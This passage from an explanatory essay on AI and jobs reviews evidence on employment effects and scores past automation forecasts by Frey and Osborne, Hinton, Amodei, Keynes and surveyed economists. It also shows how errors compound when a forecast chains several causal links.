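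They then looked for the same pattern in official records of job gains and losses in 72 US industries, from late 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Industries more exposed to language models did not clearly lose more jobs at existing workplaces or add more at new ones. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a loss at existing workplaces of 1.1% of 2019 employment (standard error 1.9), so the data are compatible with a sizeable loss or a modest gain.

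Esposito and Zhang interpret this result in two ways. AI's gains may be arriving gradually, in which case the model predicts a dip too small to detect, or AI may have had no effect on payroll employment. The industry data cannot distinguish between the two, so they do not confirm the model. They are evidence against a sudden improvement as large as the one in the simulation, because total payroll employment shows no sign of a 4.6% fall.

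Some early signs of new activity have appeared outside the payroll figures. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which new firm formation rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI could help more with founders' or workers' tasks. But the new firms tend to be small, and a founder who uses AI in place of employees may never hire many people.

### What may be different with AI

The finding that probably applies best to AI is that automation affected existing workers differently from later cohorts. Young women who had not yet become operators could choose other work, while older operators had spent years learning a job that disappeared. AI is likely to create the same difference in any profession where skills take a long time to learn, even if total employment recovers. Displaced workers should also still need strong demand elsewhere, since employers have little reason to find new uses for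 them during a recession.

Language models could affect many more people at once than dialling did. Dialling eliminated about 2% of young women's jobs in a city, and other employers could absorb the women. *GPTs are GPTs*, cited by Esposito and Zhang, estimates that language models could affect at least half the tasks of 19% of US workers. These workers are in many occupations, so a displaced paralegal who looks for another office job may find that AI has reduced hiring for those jobs too.

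AI is also spreading faster than earlier office technology. By mid-2026, 45% of employed US adults used generative AI for work, seven years after the release of GPT-2, an early language model. Computers reached about the same share in 1993, 16 years after the first mass-market PCs. Dial telephones took nearly 60 years to spread through AT&T's whole network. Workers can use AI without being replaced by it, and firms may still take years to reorganise. But faster change leaves less time for retirement and ordinary turnover to reduce the workforce without layoffs.

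The largest difference from earlier technologies may be that AI can also do some of the new tasks. A cash machine could not persuade a customer to take out a loan, and a telephone switch could not type a letter, so displaced workers, or the people who would have followed them, could move into tasks the machine could not do. Esposito and Zhang's model assumes that new products need human labour in much the same proportion as existing ones, so it would overstate the recovery in hours if AI could do most of the new work.

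## How forecasts have fared, and the case for short causal chains

Some forecasts about automation are now old enough to check. A forecaster can be wrong about what machines will be able to do, how widely employers will use them, or how prices, demand and hiring will respond. In a 1960 essay, the social scientist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would take over routine, rule-based work. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, credit him with being right, because jobs made up mostly of such work declined after 1980. Simon gave no date for that prediction. In 1965 he overestimated what machines would be able to do, predicting that within 20 years they could do any work a person can do.

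### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They asked machine-learning experts to judge the tasks in 70 occupations, then trained an algorithm on the answers and applied it to another 632. They classed an occupation as high-risk if its estimated probability of being automatable was at least 70%.

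Many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses. The think tank ITIF (2022) described it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of US jobs within 20 years. Osborne and Frey reply that their study "wasn't even a prediction", because it covered only what was technically possible, not how many jobs firms would automate. Their reply is mostly fair, although the 2013 paper did suggest a period of perhaps a decade or two.

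The scores can still be tested as a ranking. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared them with changes in employment and pay in 70 US occupations between 2019 and 2024. Average employment fell by 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. Average pay rose by 21% to 26% in all three groups, though much of that was inflation.

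These averages give every occupation the same weight, however few people work in it. The number of people working as models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131%, and without that occupation the high-risk group's average would have fallen by about 6%. The scores therefore separated low-risk occupations from the rest, but not high-risk from moderate-risk ones. Even the first distinction was weak, since employment fell in 21 of the 36 high-risk occupations and in 8 of the 16 low-risk ones. The test is also rough, because the period included the pandemic and the sample includes only occupations where AI is unusually useful or unusually useless.

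*Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, a paper from the European Union's vocational training agency, similarly reports that occupations researchers had labelled fully automatable were more likely to grow slowly or shrink over the following five years, but declined by only 2% on average.

Frey and Osborne's main error about what machines could do was expecting creative and social work to resist automation. They gave editors a 5.5% chance of being automatable and writers 3.8%, but language models now do much of that kind of work. If the 47% is read as a forecast of job losses, the larger error was about adoption and indirect effects. Employment figures alone cannot separate those two. Technical writers were given an 89% chance of being automatable, yet their employment rose by 9%, which could mean that firms automated little of their work or that demand for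 it grew.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training.

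The prediction was partly right. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, including tools that find possible tumours and help draft reports. But a Stanford radiologist told Smithsonian Magazine that even where AI is more reliable on average than a skilled radiologist, it makes some mistakes that a person would not. So a radiologist still has to evaluate its results.

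The advice was wrong. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and a persistent shortage has left some hospitals with backlogs of more than a month. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that their employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The College expects the workforce to keep growing until 2055, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025).

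Much of Hinton's mistake was to treat one task as the whole job. Radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent, explain the results and sign the reports. Hinton could have seen this from a fuller list of tasks, without any theory of indirect effects.

Demand for scans also grew, but largely because the population is ageing, which would have happened without AI. The shortage is therefore weak evidence for the Jevons paradox. Better evidence would show that AI made scans cheaper or faster and that doctors ordered more of them as a result.

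### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (by May 2030 at the latest). In the sequence Axios describes, employers stop creating and refilling posts, then replace existing staff with AI agents.

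US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). As the payroll records described earlier show, hiring of young people in exposed occupations has weakened, but by much less than half.

The entry-level job losses in the warning would also probably not be enough to cause the unemployment it predicts. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the workforce in those payroll records, and a little over half of them were in the more exposed occupations. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody found other work, the economy would lose less than 3% of its jobs, and unemployment would rise from about 4% to about 7%. Some entry-level workers are older, so the true figure could be higher, but unemployment of 10–20% would probably still require either large losses among experienced staff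 or a fall in spending.

Unemployment reaches 11.9%, within Amodei's range, in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, which assumes that AI spreads quickly and mostly replaces workers. The headline of Jassem's (2026) report on these scenarios, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, is easy to read as a forecast, but the economists gave the scenarios no probabilities.

Amodei later took indirect effects into account. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei cited the Jevons paradox and argued that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. But at that productivity, everyone keeps their job only if customers want ten times as much output. If customers want only five times as much, half the jobs disappear. Amodei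 added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause severe disruption before demand catches up.

In June he suggested that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property" of AI. His later statements allow for both growth and lasting losses, so the figures from 2025 are the easiest to score. So far, the shortfall seems to come from AI's uneven abilities and limited adoption. Until firms automate much more work, the forecast provides little evidence about indirect effects.

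### Forecasts of indirect effects

John Maynard Keynes was one of the few people tracing indirect effects who made a forecast with a number and a date. In the 1930 essay that popularised the term "technological unemployment", he predicted that within a century living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold and people would work about 15 hours a week. Living standards have risen about as much as he expected, but a full-time week is still more than twice as long as he predicted. Keynes was roughly right about productivity but wrong about how people would respond to it, because they used most of the gain to consume more.

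In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this forecast with Amodei's warnings. McCrory points out that there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and that unemployment has not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude.

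Unemployment has fallen slightly since then, so the forecast is on course. But if unemployment rises before July 2027, judging the forecast will require estimating how much of the rise AI caused. Citrini's essay also gives a date and an unemployment rate, but presents them as a scenario.

Forecasts of output will take longer to test. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, compares Acemoglu's estimate of about 1% more US GDP over ten years with Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7% for the world. Neither forecast period ends before the 2030s. Too few forecasts have been completed to tell which approach is more accurate.

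### What economists and forecasters expect

Surveys can at least collect forecasts that researchers can score later. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with records of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave an overall forecast and another that assumed rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

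| Median forecast | GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | The same, with rapid AI progress | Participation in 2050 | The same, with rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. They gave a 47% chance to moderate progress, in which AI could do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. Yet their median forecast for GDP growth up to 2030 was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, puts their unemployment forecast under rapid progress at 6%, well below Amodei's range.

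Economists most often attributed the modest growth to slow and uneven adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Respondents who expected much faster growth tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

The forecasts spread widely around the medians. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% ran from about 45% to 65%. The low end would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce, while the high end is above today's rate.

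Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expect different rates of AI progress. This suggests that better estimates of adoption and indirect effects would do more to settle the disagreement than better forecasts of AI capabilities. But the progress scenarios stop at 2030. Two economists with different forecasts for 2050 may also disagree about how much AI will improve after 2030, and that disagreement would appear in the analysis as one about economic effects.

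Economists' forecasts for individual occupations had no visible relationship with the 2023 exposure scores, possibly because many things besides AI affect employment. More surprisingly, the scores also did not predict which occupations economists expected to do worse under rapid progress than in their overall forecast. The sample was small, and the rapid scenario includes capable robots, which would affect manual jobs with low exposure scores.

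These experts may not be typical, since the researchers contacted 4,866 and ended up with 121. The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, which may be poor practice for predicting the economy of 2050. Other surveys also find disagreement about the size and timing of AI's effects. In a 2025 Clark Center poll of leading economists, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring panel expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed.

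### Why extra links can make a forecast worse

A forecaster who traces indirect effects multiplies one uncertain number by another. Suppose a forecast has three links, and the estimate for each could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty is a factor of

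exp(√3 × ln 1.5) ≈ 2.

Assuming that these errors are independent is optimistic, because someone who overestimates how reliable AI will be is likely to overestimate adoption, price cuts and staff cuts too. That brings the total error closer to 3.4.

Errors matter even more when large effects offset each other. In Lennox and Dixon's simulation of Australia, AI removes about 1.79 million professional jobs at unchanged output, and growth restores about 1.71 million. If growth restored 5% more jobs, the net loss of about 80,000 would become a small gain. An estimate of the hours AI saves doesn't depend on that subtraction and can be checked by an employer. This is the best reason to keep forecasts close to tasks. The radiologist forecast is another, since a more careful count of tasks would have avoided much of the error.

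But leaving out a link is also an assumption, because it sets that link's multiplier to exactly one. Suppose AI could save 10% of the hours in an occupation. A forecaster estimates that firms will use it for half of that work, that half of the hours saved will lead to job cuts instead of more output, and that half of the displaced workers will not find other jobs. The forecast is then that 10% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25% of the workers end up without a job. If each of the three estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the result could range from 0.4% to 4.2%.

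Treating the task count as a forecast of job losses gives 10%, more than twice the top of that range. The figure looks more precise only because it assumes full adoption, no extra output and no new jobs for displaced workers. A link is therefore worth adding when there is good evidence that its multiplier differs from one by a larger factor than the likely error in estimating it. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, for example, a link with a multiplier of 0.5 is worth adding, but one with a multiplier of 1.1 is not.

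Forecasts that stop at tasks still include the uncertainty in the task count. Osborne and Frey compare their estimate that machines could automate 47% of jobs with two later estimates, 9% from researchers at Mannheim and 14% from the OECD. The highest is about five times the lowest. Three uncertain causal links with independent errors would add a further range of about fourfold from lowest to highest.

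Researchers can sometimes measure the combined result of a causal chain instead of multiplying estimates for each link. Feigenbaum and Gross did this when they compared young women's employment in cities with and without dial telephones. Their estimate has a single margin of error and includes every local response, whether or not anyone anticipated it. However, researchers can make such a measurement only after the technology has spread.

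### Predicting each link in advance

A story with enough causal links can also explain any outcome. If law firms hire fewer paralegals, one can say AI has replaced them. If firms hire more, one can say cheaper legal work has attracted new clients, and if hiring stays the same, that the two effects have cancelled out. Each explanation may be correct, but a theory that fits all three results doesn't predict which one will occur.

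The remedy is to write down beforehand what each link should produce, by when, and what result would count against it. For the firm that reviews contracts, a forecast for the two years after it adopts AI might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Link | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Hours per review fall by 40–60% | A fall of less than 20% |
| Price | Fees fall by 20–30% | Fees stay the same |
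| Demand | Clients send 30–60% more contracts | An increase of less than 10% |
| Job design | The firm hires a third fewer graduates | Graduate hiring does not fall |

The first and third rows together imply that total reviewing hours will fall by between 4% and 48%. That range is wide, but the separate predictions make the forecast easier to test. If total hours fell by 25% but fees never changed, the total would be within the range even though the forecaster was wrong about prices. Any extra contracts would have to have come from something else, such as a busy year for mergers.

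Karger and colleagues' survey already separates one link in the chain, AI's abilities, from the rest. In 2030, researchers can judge which scenario best describes those abilities and score the forecasts made for it. They will not be able to tell whether a wrong forecast of labor force participation came from a mistake about adoption, prices or demand, because the main forecasts cover only final outcomes such as GDP and participation. Respondents already spent an average of eight hours on the survey, so a few questions about those links would add little to their work.
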